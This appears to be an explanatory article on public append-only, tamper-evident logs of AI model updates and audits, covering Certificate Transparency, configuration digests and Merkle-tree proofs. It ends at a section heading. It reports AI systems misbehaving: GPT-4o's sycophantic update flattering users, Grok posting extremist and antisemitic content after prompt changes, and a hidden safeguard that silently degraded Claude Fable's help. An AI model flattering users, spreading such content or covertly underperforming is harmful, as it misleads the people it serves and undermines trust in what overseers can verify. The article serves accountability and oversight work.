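# Public Append-Only Logs of AI Model Updates and Audits: Tamper Evidence, Disclosure and Privacy

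## What a public log of AI changes is for

A public log of AI changes is a list that anyone can read, in which developers record changes to their models and auditors record the results of safety tests. New records go at the end, and cryptography lets outsiders detect if somebody alters or deletes an old one. Engineers call such a list append-only and tamper-evident, and some writers call it a ledger. The technique comes from web security, where people have used public logs to find wrongly issued website certificates since the 2010s. In AI, its purpose is to give people outside a company stronger evidence than the company's word of what a model was at an earlier date and what its makers said about it then.

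### The developer's word

Commercial AI models change after release. A developer can retrain the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), replace a safety filter or send some questions to a different model, all under one product name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for changes that materially affect users and that the provider does not disclose. The paper scores nine companies that sell access to their own models on what an outsider could learn from public documents and ordinary access. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation. Eight kept a changelog, mostly for launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) documented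 changes in how existing models behave, and two flagged changes relevant to safety. A single rater did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. A low score means that public evidence is lacking and does not establish misconduct.

Users can't tell from a stable name which version of a model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" had pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two models at once in August 2026, when ChatGPT users received a new version while the company's coding product, Codex, kept the July one.

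Even the developer may take a while to work out what changed. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three unrelated product changes, the first of them a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers. The weights had not changed. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. A dated public list of changes would have let users compare their complaints with what had changed and when. An ordinary honest changelog would have been enough for that, but tamper evidence becomes useful when outsiders have reason to doubt the list itself.

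Announcements and test results change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reports the model's evaluations, first gave a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, a web-research test. The company lowered it to 74.01% in March after a better check for cheating found nine more invalid solutions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models", saying this matched the wording of an earlier promise. Readers know of both edits because Anthropic chose to note them openly, and the earlier text survives only with the company and anyone who saved a copy. Abraham and Bucknall had to rebuild some of their evidence from Internet Archive snapshots.

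The problem is worse when a developer and its critics disagree about which model is running. On 12 February 2026, Google shipped an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. The inference is plausible, but outsiders could not confirm or refute it because no record from the day of the update tied Deep Think to a particular model.

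### The terms and the parties

A *digest* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. Changing one character of a test report produces a very different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second report with the same digest. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given text, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes signatures as evidence the signer cannot later disown.

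An *entry* is one signed record, such as a model update or an audit result, and the *log* is the append-only list of entries. A *checkpoint* is a signed statement that gives the number of entries in the log and a single digest of them all, computed with a hash tree. A *commitment* is a published value that binds its owner to hidden data. The owner can later reveal the data or prove something about it, but cannot change it.

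A fictional developer keeps a log of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, for a product called Model A. One entry reports a safety score of 91%, and the developer later wants to change it to 94%. Editing the entry changes its digest and the summary digest of the whole log. Anyone who kept the old checkpoint has a signed summary digest that the edited log cannot reproduce. The legitimate way to correct the score is to add a new entry, which leaves the old figure visible.

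Six parties are involved. The *developer* builds or serves the model and submits entries. The *log operator*, which may be the developer or someone else, runs the log and signs checkpoints. An *auditor* examines the AI system and submits findings. (Web-security engineers also speak of auditing the log itself, which is a different job.) A *witness* is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if it extends the checkpoints that witness has already signed. A *monitor* reads the entries and looks for wrong, suspicious or missing ones. The *user* relies on what the log contains. Witnesses and monitors are easily confused, but only monitors need to understand the entries. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* stresses this difference because designers tend to provide for witnesses and forget monitors.

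### What happened to DigiNotar

The model for these logs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate authority signs certificates to vouch that a cryptographic key belongs to a given web address. Browsers trust several hundred authorities, and any of them can vouch for any address. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into one, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, one of which was used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. *Certificate Transparency*, by the Google engineer Ben Laurie, reports that DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month and had no complete record of the fraudulent certificates, so the true number may never be known. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

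Two months later, Laurie and Langley (2011) proposed in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* that authorities publish every certificate in a public log and that browsers require proof of publication. They considered three things a rogue authority could do. If it kept a bad certificate out of the log, browsers would reject the certificate because it had no proof. If it logged the certificate, browsers would accept it, but the real owner of the address would see it and have it revoked. If it conspired with a log operator to fabricate a proof, some users would be harmed for a time, but once anyone compared the proof with the public log, they would have evidence against the operator, and browsers would stop trusting that operator.

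Google opened the first log in March 2013, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. Chrome began requiring logging for certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple followed that October. By then the logs had already revealed that Symantec, a large American certificate authority, had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and the major platforms went on to drop it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 revision of the standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains that logs let the people affected by a bad certificate find out about it, but do not prevent anyone from issuing one. It adds that the mechanism would work for any kind of data.

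Somebody still has to check the log for a problem to be found. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public internet service run by Cloudflare. Fina submitted the certificates to the public logs and later attributed them to internal testing. Cloudflare runs a log and a monitoring service of its own, yet it learned of the problem from outsiders in September 2025. One of them, Zhang (2025), pointed out in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare concedes that its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses and that it had not turned alerts on for all its own names because they produced too much noise. It also calls the detection lucky. Most software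 that uses the 1.1.1.1 service does not require certificates to be logged, so it would not have rejected these if Fina had kept them out of the logs.

Two features of the web system do not automatically carry over to AI. First, browsers enforce logging by rejecting certificates that are not logged. A log of model changes needs a similar way to enforce logging, or developers will log only what suits them. Second, every certificate identifies the owner of a web address, who can easily tell whether the certificate is genuine and has a strong reason to check. A log entry about a filter change in Model A does not identify anyone with that knowledge and motive.

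### Changelogs, audit trails and blockchains

A changelog's owner can edit it. Even if it is carefully kept, as the two Anthropic examples are, someone reading it today cannot tell whether a line has been removed since last month.

A company's internal audit trail can be a good deal more rigorous and still leave outsiders no better off. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) starts from the worry that a firm able to rewrite the history of how its model adapted could erase the very drift that preceded a failure. The remedy is to chain the records by digest:

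`h(t) = Hash( W(t) ‖ h(t−1) ‖ Hash(B(t)) )`

Here W(t) stands for the model's weights at step t, B(t) for further data from that step, and ‖ for joining the pieces end to end. Because each digest goes into the next, altering the weights recorded at any step changes every later digest, and a validator who holds the last one can check the entire history against it. But a firm that has shown the last digest to nobody can alter an old record, recompute everything that follows and produce a chain that looks intact. A log is therefore tamper-evident to the public when its digests are chained and outsiders hold earlier checkpoints.

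*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, defines a blockchain as a decentralised system in which a group of computers comes to a consensus on the current state. A public log has one operator and needs no consensus, because outsiders only check the operator's work. Laurie rejected a Bitcoin-based design for certificates because of its energy use and because whoever establishes the consensus becomes a new party to trust. The energy objection applies more to Bitcoin than to blockchains in general. The trust objection is harder to answer, but a single operator can go offline or refuse an entry, and the survey counts resistance to both among the distinctive strengths of blockchains.

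An operator can also show different versions of the log to different people, called a *split view*. According to the later standard, which Laurie helped edit, split views defeat its checks, so people must treat each log as a trusted third party until another mechanism lets them compare what they have seen. In his earlier article, Laurie argued that nobody needs to trust a log, because anyone can detect its misbehavior. The standard's position is sounder for anyone designing a log today, and it is the reason for having witnesses.

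### Unaltered is not the same as true

A well-run log can show that a developer made a statement, that the statement existed by a certain time, and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot show that the statement is true because, as transparency.dev notes, people can log lies too. A checkpoint that others hold proves that an entry is at least as old as the checkpoint, but a date written inside the entry is just another claim. Public logs of web certificates exposed backdating by WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority.

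Allen and colleagues describe the idea that recording a model on a blockchain makes it trustworthy as a misconception in their field, and their reasons apply to any log. A record of where training data came from does not prove that the developer used that data. Even knowing the data exactly would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour, because the training procedure and the computing environment also shape it. Repeating the training generally cannot confirm the weights, since most training involves randomness that a second run will not reproduce. Even with access to the weights, there is no generally effective way to find a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A record that model X gave answer Z to question Y does not by itself prove that X produced Z, and Z could be wrong even if X did produce it.

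When a developer publishes the digest of an openly released model in a public log, users can check whether the file they downloaded is authentic. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders have no file to compare, so the digest remains the developer's claim until other evidence, such as attestation from secure hardware, connects it to the server answering users' queries.

A public log preserves evidence of a publisher's false claims, though it can't prevent them. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that readers must take today's model cards (the developer's own summaries of a model) at face value, because nothing stops a publisher from lying in them. A false log entry is signed and stays in the log, so anyone who later finds the truth can compare the two. This is useful only if the entry makes a claim that somebody could find to be false. In *The Architecture of Accountability*,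 Hayden Blauzvern asks of any logged claim who makes it, who relies on it, who can verify it and who acts if it fails. His example of a claim that nobody can test is that one text editor is better than another. "Model A is safe" has much the same problem. "Model A refused 91 of the 100 requests in test set T, run on 3 March" can be tested, provided that someone besides the developer has access to the model and the test set.

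Anyone who builds or judges a log of AI changes therefore has five questions to answer:

1. **Is the entry there?** A user who relies on an entry needs proof that it sits in the same log that monitors read.
2. **Is the past intact?** Today's log must contain yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order.
3. **Is anything missing?** Digests protect what the developer submitted and reveal nothing about an update that the developer kept back.
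4. **Does the entry match what runs?** A faultless record of one model is no use to people whose questions go to another.
5. **Who was harmed by publishing it?** An entry can expose a weakness that attackers will use, or a person's private data, and an append-only log has no clean way to take it back.

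## Deciding what to record and how to identify a model

Two different products can share the same weights, so a log needs more than a digest of the weights to tell them apart. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's system card, the two have the same weights, and Fable has additional safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding in a command-line environment, Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the rest of the task after a safety refusal. If a log held only weight digests, Mythos and Fable would look like one model, and a reader could easily apply a Mythos result to Fable.

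### The parts of the served system

People use a *served system*, meaning everything that shapes an answer: the weights, number format, system prompt, filters, routing, sampling settings and tools. A developer can change most of these independently.

Retraining changes the weights, sometimes with effects that the developer neither wanted nor tested for. Developers also often change the number format, which is the precision with which the system stores its numbers. Quantization, for example, saves memory by compressing weights from 16 bits per number to 8 or 4. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that this usually makes a model less safe, although it can either weaken or strengthen the tendency to refuse. Developers can also compress the cache in which a running model keeps its intermediate results, without changing the weight files. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses 1,894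 prompts to test, among other things, whether compressing the cache turns refusals into compliance. A log therefore needs to record the number formats of both the weights and the cache.

A system prompt can compensate for a weakness in a model's weights. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely addressed this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. People who use the models elsewhere do not necessarily get this correction.

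Filters are usually small classifiers that score a request or an answer for danger and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more dangerous ones through. Routing decides which model receives a request. Sampling settings control the output's randomness and maximum length, and tools let the model search the web or operate a computer. Anthropic attributes a change in a Mythos score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, to a bug fix in a zoom tool and an increase in the output limit per turn from 16,000 tokens (word fragments) to 128,000.

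Tools also bring in material the developer does not control. In July 2025 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, said that Grok 4 had no surname and so searched the web when users asked for one. Willison (2025) reports that these searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt in response. A log can record that change and the search tool's settings, but not changes to the web pages the tool finds.

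One way to identify the whole configuration is to compute a digest for each part and then a digest of those digests:

`D = Hash( d(weights) ‖ d(format) ‖ d(prompt) ‖ d(filters) ‖ d(routing) ‖ d(sampling) ‖ d(tools) )`

Here d(x) is the digest of the files or settings for part x. If an entry lists the seven digests along with D, a reader can see which part changed, but not how much it changed. Developers can also make mistakes when computing a digest over the many files that hold a large model's weights.

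A product name can refer to different configurations depending on circumstances such as the time, the region or the type of account. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a name stable over a set of circumstances if it leads to the same configuration in all of them. Other people can use a safety claim about a named system only if the name is stable over the circumstances in which they rely on the claim. The paper counts a name as unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations, which leaves the definition imprecise until somebody decides which differences are material.

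Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the most detailed identifier they could find, a field called system_fingerprint that OpenAI returned with some responses and described as identifying the configuration behind them. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints for six OpenAI model names, keeping the prompt, account and all settings constant. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses for its name. Even names with a fixed date, which users treat as frozen versions, produced dozens. The field therefore cannot serve as a reference for a safety claim. Different values do not necessarily mean different model behavior, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers and many of the differences may be in hardware or serving software. OpenAI has since deprecated the field.

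### Claude Fable's hidden safeguard

Anthropic's system card of 9 June 2026 described a safeguard against using Fable to develop rival frontier models. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. When the safeguard detected such a request, it would make Claude less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". It would not tell the user or switch to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

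Prompt modification changes the instructions that accompany a request. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal activations as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning typically trains a small set of extra weights that the system can attach to the original ones. None of these methods needs to alter the original weight files, so the digest of those files would have stayed the same. So would a digest of the standard system prompt. To capture a safeguard like this, a log has to cover both the rule for when to intervene and the intervention itself.

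Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner with few false alarms. Anthropic said it had made the wrong tradeoff and apologised. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

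According to the revised card, how the fallback works depends on where people use Fable. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice. Through the programming interface (API), the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason, though developers can opt in to a fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and nobody can turn it off. An entry that named only "Fable 5" would therefore be ambiguous, so entries also need a field for the deployment.

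Anthropic noted the replacement in the card's changelog. The card now describes the first version only as a "runtime modification" of Claude's capabilities, so readers who want to know the methods depend on people who copied the old text.

Anthropic's published constitution describes how it wants Claude to behave, which includes being open about any way it is failing to help. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly made the system do the opposite, whatever the model had learned in training. Forethought adds that a developer could use the same methods to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive subject, or only for members of one political party. The developer could introduce and withdraw such a change quickly, and outsiders would find it very hard to notice. Forethought therefore wants companies to publish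 "system specs" describing how the whole deployed system behaves, and to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions.

Forethought concedes that such pledges give rather weak protection until third parties can verify them. A log would help because readers could compare what a system spec promises with the changes the developer recorded. But the Fable case also shows a limit of logging. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the introduction to its 319-page system card, but concealed whether it had acted in a particular conversation. A log entry would have recorded the same disclosure, but it would not have told any user that their own answer was affected.

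### GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

Changes to a model can follow one another within days, and a published record can miss them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, but a log would have needed entries for the new weights, the emergency prompt and the rollback.

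Three weeks later, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and said that whoever made it had bypassed its review process. This was the second such incident that year. In February, an unapproved change had briefly made Grok censor sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code and its history.

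The published history soon proved incomplete. On 7 July a change elsewhere in xAI's code reintroduced old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic messages during the 16 hours the change was live. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI held responsible, including an instruction not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison looked for that line in the published history and could not find it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live.

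That advice applies to any log of AI changes. An employee who evades review is unlikely to log the change, so the software that puts it into service should create the entry. The entry should also record the full instructions that the model receives, because the file that engineers edit may contain only part of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI's repository had expanded by November 2025 to include instructions that xAI adds to requests from outside developers, while Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier systems.

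### Event types and fields

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) is the most useful starting point for deciding which events to record. Its scheme was designed for records kept within and between organisations, so that investigators could establish which version of a model was live and who had approved it. The scheme covers a model's history from training data to incidents, and treats human decisions as separate events.

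| Stage | Typical events | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Choice of data, training run, release decision | Sources, licences, filtering, training configuration |
| Adaptation and evaluation | Fine-tuning, test, registration of a finished model | Versions of data and code, results, digests of the weights |
| Deployment | Launch, change of rollout, change of configuration | Prompt, sampling settings, tools, safety layers, who can roll back |
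| Operation | Filter triggered, behaviour drifting, incident opened or resolved | Evidence, decision taken, follow-up |
| Decisions at any stage | Approval, waiver of a control, formal statement | Who decided, why, for what scope and on what conditions |

All events share these fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program responsible, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, two digests that chain the record to the previous one, and an optional signature. Particular industries can add requirements. For example, a profile for high-risk uses might require an approval before every launch, a rule that software can check.

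This scheme needs some changes for a public log. The log should omit events for individual requests, which could number in the millions and expose users. Signatures should be compulsory, because outsiders need evidence of who made each statement. The log itself can take over chaining the records. Entries about a served system also need the old and new configuration digests, the part that changed, the users affected, and any tests of the new configuration.

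A record can have every field filled in and still not identify what it describes. In the sample record that Ojewale and colleagues print, a dataset's version is "latest" and its licence is "unknown". Digests can show that the record hasn't been altered, but "latest" will refer to a different version after the next release. Model names can have the same problem. tairc explains in *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* that Anthropic documents its dated model identifiers as fixed, while Google offers names containing "latest" that it moves to newer models. An entry should give the fixed identifier or, preferably, the digest.

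### When a change needs an entry

The simplest rule is to log every release. It suits developers, who already publish system cards for major models, but it lets them decide what counts as a release. OpenAI did not announce its GPT-4o update, and it would be unlikely to have called Sunday night's emergency prompt a release. The rule also misses A/B tests, in which a developer gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results, and routing changes that send some users to a weaker model.

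Another rule is to log a change only if it makes a measurable difference to behaviour. Which changes qualify then depends on how behaviour is measured. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning by examining the probabilities that some services return with each token. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three tests that use only a model's outputs, and none reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test, which can raise false alarms and miss real changes, so a log's designer would have to choose an acceptable rate of each.

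Small safety tests also miss many changes. Suppose a model refuses 91 of 100 dangerous requests before an update and 88 of 100 others after it. The standard error of the difference is about 4.3 percentage points, so the three-point drop could easily be chance. Using the same requests both times helps, but the total can still hide changes in opposite directions. If the model starts complying with five requests it used to refuse and starts refusing five it used to comply with, the score stays at 91. For this reason, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tracks each prompt separately.

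Routing by user makes averages even less informative. Fable's hidden safeguard was to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so even if every affected request had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by at most about 0.03 percentage points. Developers often run A/B tests to find out whether a change matters, so some users get the change before its effect is known. In an emergency, there may be no time to measure anything. Developers can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Its standard tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It launched the model even though some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off.

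Logging every change avoids these judgements but produces many more entries. If each new value of OpenAI's fingerprint had required an entry, there would have been more than 200 in two months under the name GPT-4.1 alone, and monitors would soon have stopped reading them. Cloudflare had left some of its certificate alerts off for much the same reason. Ojewale and colleagues write that their aim is "not to preserve every low-level knob", but to record enough to tell when a change in configuration plausibly explains a change in outcomes.

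The best compromise is to log every change to the seven parts of the served system that reaches real users, however small the developer thinks it is, and to summarise routine hardware and software maintenance at fixed intervals. An A/B test needs one entry when it starts, with the digests of both versions and the share of users on each, and another when it ends. When routing depends on the user, the log records the routing rule and the systems it can choose between, but not individual decisions. An emergency fix gets a short automatic entry as it goes live, and the developer adds the reasons and tests by a set deadline. A dishonest developer could still report a real change as maintenance, but would have to sign a false statement to do so.

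Measured differences can still help decide when to repeat a test. Tairc argues that the decision should depend on the claim the test supports. A casual demonstration may need only a date, but a test that supports a consequential public service may need repeating after any relevant change to the model, the prompt or the safety layer.

### The log of Model A

The log of the fictional Model A follows this rule. Its eight entries cover about seven weeks of 2026.

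| Entry | Date | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 March | Weights released | Digest of the 16-bit weights |
| 1 | 2 March | System prompt | Digest of the first prompt, with the initial filters, routing, sampling settings and tools |
| 2 | 4 March | Developer's evaluation result | Model A refused 91 of the 100 requests in test set T on 3 March |
| 3 | 12 March | Safety-filter threshold | The filter now blocks requests that score above 0.60, where the limit was 0.50 |
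| 4 | 26 March | Compressed weights | 8-bit weights replace the 16-bit ones |
| 5 | 7 April | System prompt changed | A new prompt replaces the one in entry 1 |
| 6 | 20 April | Outside audit | An auditor reports on the system as entry 5 left it |
| 7 | 22 April | Rollback | The developer restores the prompt from entry 1 |

Entry 5 reads as follows, with the digests shortened.

| Field | Value in entry 5 |
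|---|---|
| Position in the log | 5, assigned by the log operator |
| Event type | Serving configuration changed |
| System and deployment | Model A, consumer app, all regions |
| Submitted by | The developer's deployment software |
| In force from | 7 April 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Share of users | 100% |
| Part changed | System prompt |
| Prompt digest | Old 3fa1…, new b70c… |
| Configuration digest | Old 91de…, new 5c48… |
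| Unchanged parts | Weights and number format as in entry 4; filters as in entry 3; routing, sampling settings and tools as in entry 1 |
| Reason | Users complained that Model A refused ordinary questions about medicines |
| Expected effect | Fewer refusals of harmless medical questions, and no other change in refusals |
| Tests of this configuration | None; entry 2 tested an earlier configuration |
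| Approved by | Head of product safety, 6 April 2026 |
| Signature | The developer's, over every field except the position |

The developer may keep some fields private. The expected effect is worth requiring because an outsider can test it, for instance by checking whether Model A now helps with dangerous requests it used to refuse. The developer has to enter "none" in the field for tests when there are none, since a blank might mean somebody forgot it.

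The configuration digests are useful again at entry 7, where a rollback restores the old prompt but leaves the compressed weights and the looser filter in place. The digest therefore returns to 91de…, its value just before entry 5. The developer's score of 91 out of 100 came from the 16-bit weights and the stricter filter, and the outside audit examined the prompt that the developer has now withdrawn. The log therefore contains no test of the configuration Model A is now running.

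## Building a log whose past cannot be rewritten unnoticed

Entry 2 holds the developer's only safety score for Model A, so it is the entry the developer has most reason to alter later. An outsider should be able to detect such a change without keeping a copy of the whole log or rereading it all.

### Hash chains

The simplest structure that exposes the change is a hash chain, in which each entry carries the digest of the one before. If e(i) is the content of entry i, the running digest c(i) is:

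`c(i) = Hash( c(i−1) ‖ Hash(e(i)) )`

With SHA-256, a common hash function, every digest is 32 bytes long. Editing entry 2 changes every running digest from c(2) onwards, so anyone who has kept c(5) can detect the edit.

However, checking a chain takes work proportional to its length. To confirm entry 2 against c(7), a reader needs c(1) and the digests of entries 3 to 7, and has to recompute each running digest from c(2) to c(7). In a log of a million entries, confirming the first one against the latest running digest takes about a million digests, or 32 megabytes.

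This is no burden for eight entries, and a developer who logged a few changes a day could use a chain for years. It becomes a burden when many developers share a log, or when a phone has to check an entry before it uses a service. PunkGo, a system that records what AI agents do on a person's own computer, avoids the problem by using a tree of digests. *Right to History* (Jing Zhang, 2026) reports that PunkGo needs only 448 bytes, or fourteen digests, to prove that an entry is among 10,000 others.

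### A Merkle tree over eight entries

This kind of tree is called a Merkle tree. It combines digests in pairs until only one, the *root*, is left. The Certificate Transparency standard of Laurie and colleagues defines it with two formulas, one for the leaves at the bottom and one for the nodes above them:

```
leaf:  L(i) = Hash( 0x00 ‖ e(i) )
node:  N    = Hash( 0x01 ‖ left ‖ right )
```

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1, and "left" and "right" are the two digests directly below the node. If N(4–5) is the node that covers entries 4 and 5, Model A's log looks like this:

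```
                    N(0–7)  = root
                 /          \
           N(0–3)            N(4–7)
           /    \            /    \
      N(0–1)  N(2–3)    N(4–5)  N(6–7)
       /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
      L0  L1  L2  L3    L4  L5  L6  L7
```

The prefixes stop anyone from passing off a node as an entry. Without them, N(4–5) would be the digest of a 64-byte string, L(4) followed by L(5), and someone could present that string as an entry. A log of four such strings would have the same root as Model A's eight real entries, so the root would no longer identify a single list. With the prefixes, the hash input always starts with the byte 0 for an entry and the byte 1 for a node. A forger would therefore have to find two different inputs with the same digest, which is not feasible.

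The number of entries need not be a power of two. The standard splits a list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, then splits each part the same way. When Model A's log had six entries, entries 0 to 3 were on the left and entries 4 and 5 on the right, and the root was `Hash( 0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–5) )`. The number of entries alone determines the tree's shape, so operators and readers always build the same one.

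### Proving that entry 5 is in the log

Suppose a user has a copy of entry 5, which records the new system prompt, and a signed checkpoint for size 8. The user wants to know whether the entry is in the log that the checkpoint describes. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three digests: L(4), N(6–7) and N(0–3). The user's software then works up from the entry to the root:

```
L(5)   = Hash( 0x00 ‖ e(5) )
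N(4–5) = Hash( 0x01 ‖ L(4)   ‖ L(5)   )
N(4–7) = Hash( 0x01 ‖ N(4–5) ‖ N(6–7) )
N(0–7) = Hash( 0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–7) )
```

If the last digest equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 5 is in the log at position 5. The software uses the position to determine which side each supplied digest goes on. In binary, 5 is 101. In a full tree like this one, the software reads the bits from right to left, putting the supplied digest on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. To pass off a different entry as entry 5, a forger would have to find digests that still led to the signed root, which would require two different inputs with the same digest.

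Every doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20), the proof needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Monitors read the whole log, so they can instead recompute the root to confirm that they have received every entry the checkpoint covers.

### Proving that the past is unchanged

An inclusion proof concerns a single version of the log. To compare two versions, a reader needs a consistency proof. Suppose an outsider saved the checkpoint for size 6 on 8 April, the day after entry 5, and fetches the checkpoint for size 8 on 22 April. The operator sends N(4–5), N(6–7) and N(0–3), and the outsider computes both roots from them:

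```
size 6:  root   = Hash( 0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–5) )

size 8:  N(4–7) = Hash( 0x01 ‖ N(4–5) ‖ N(6–7) )
         root   = Hash( 0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–7) )
```

If both results match the signed checkpoints, both versions contain the same entries 0 to 5 in the same order. The outsider does not need to see any of the entries.

Suppose that on 15 April the developer, who also runs the log, changes the score in entry 2 from 91 to 94. This changes L(2), N(2–3) and N(0–3), and the developer builds the size-8 root from the new N(0–3). The proof can include only one value of N(0–3). The new value gives the correct size-8 root but the wrong size-6 root, and the old value does the reverse. The developer therefore cannot produce a valid proof, and the outsider holds two signed checkpoints that contradict each other.

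Under the standard, a consistency proof contains at most one more digest than the tree has levels, so a log with a million entries needs at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes. But if the developer had changed entry 2 on 5 March, before any checkpoint covering it had left the company, every later proof would still have worked. Operators should therefore send out checkpoints soon after adding entries, because an entry can be edited unnoticed until a checkpoint covering it is sent out.

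### What a checkpoint signs

A checkpoint is a small text file. In the format of *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for public logs, the one for Model A would look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
log.model-a.example
8
pX4c…

— log.model-a.example 9fKe…
```

The first three lines of a checkpoint give the log's name, size and root, and the operator's signature follows. Independent witnesses can add their own signatures underneath. Slides hosted by IACR, a cryptography association, show a checkpoint for 109,482 entries that contains only those three lines, the operator's signature and a witness's signature. The size is needed because it determines the shape of the tree. None of these lines gives a date.

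The specification forbids an operator from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with any it signed before. It also recommends signing with ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which suits records that people may want to check decades from now.

### Correcting a mistake

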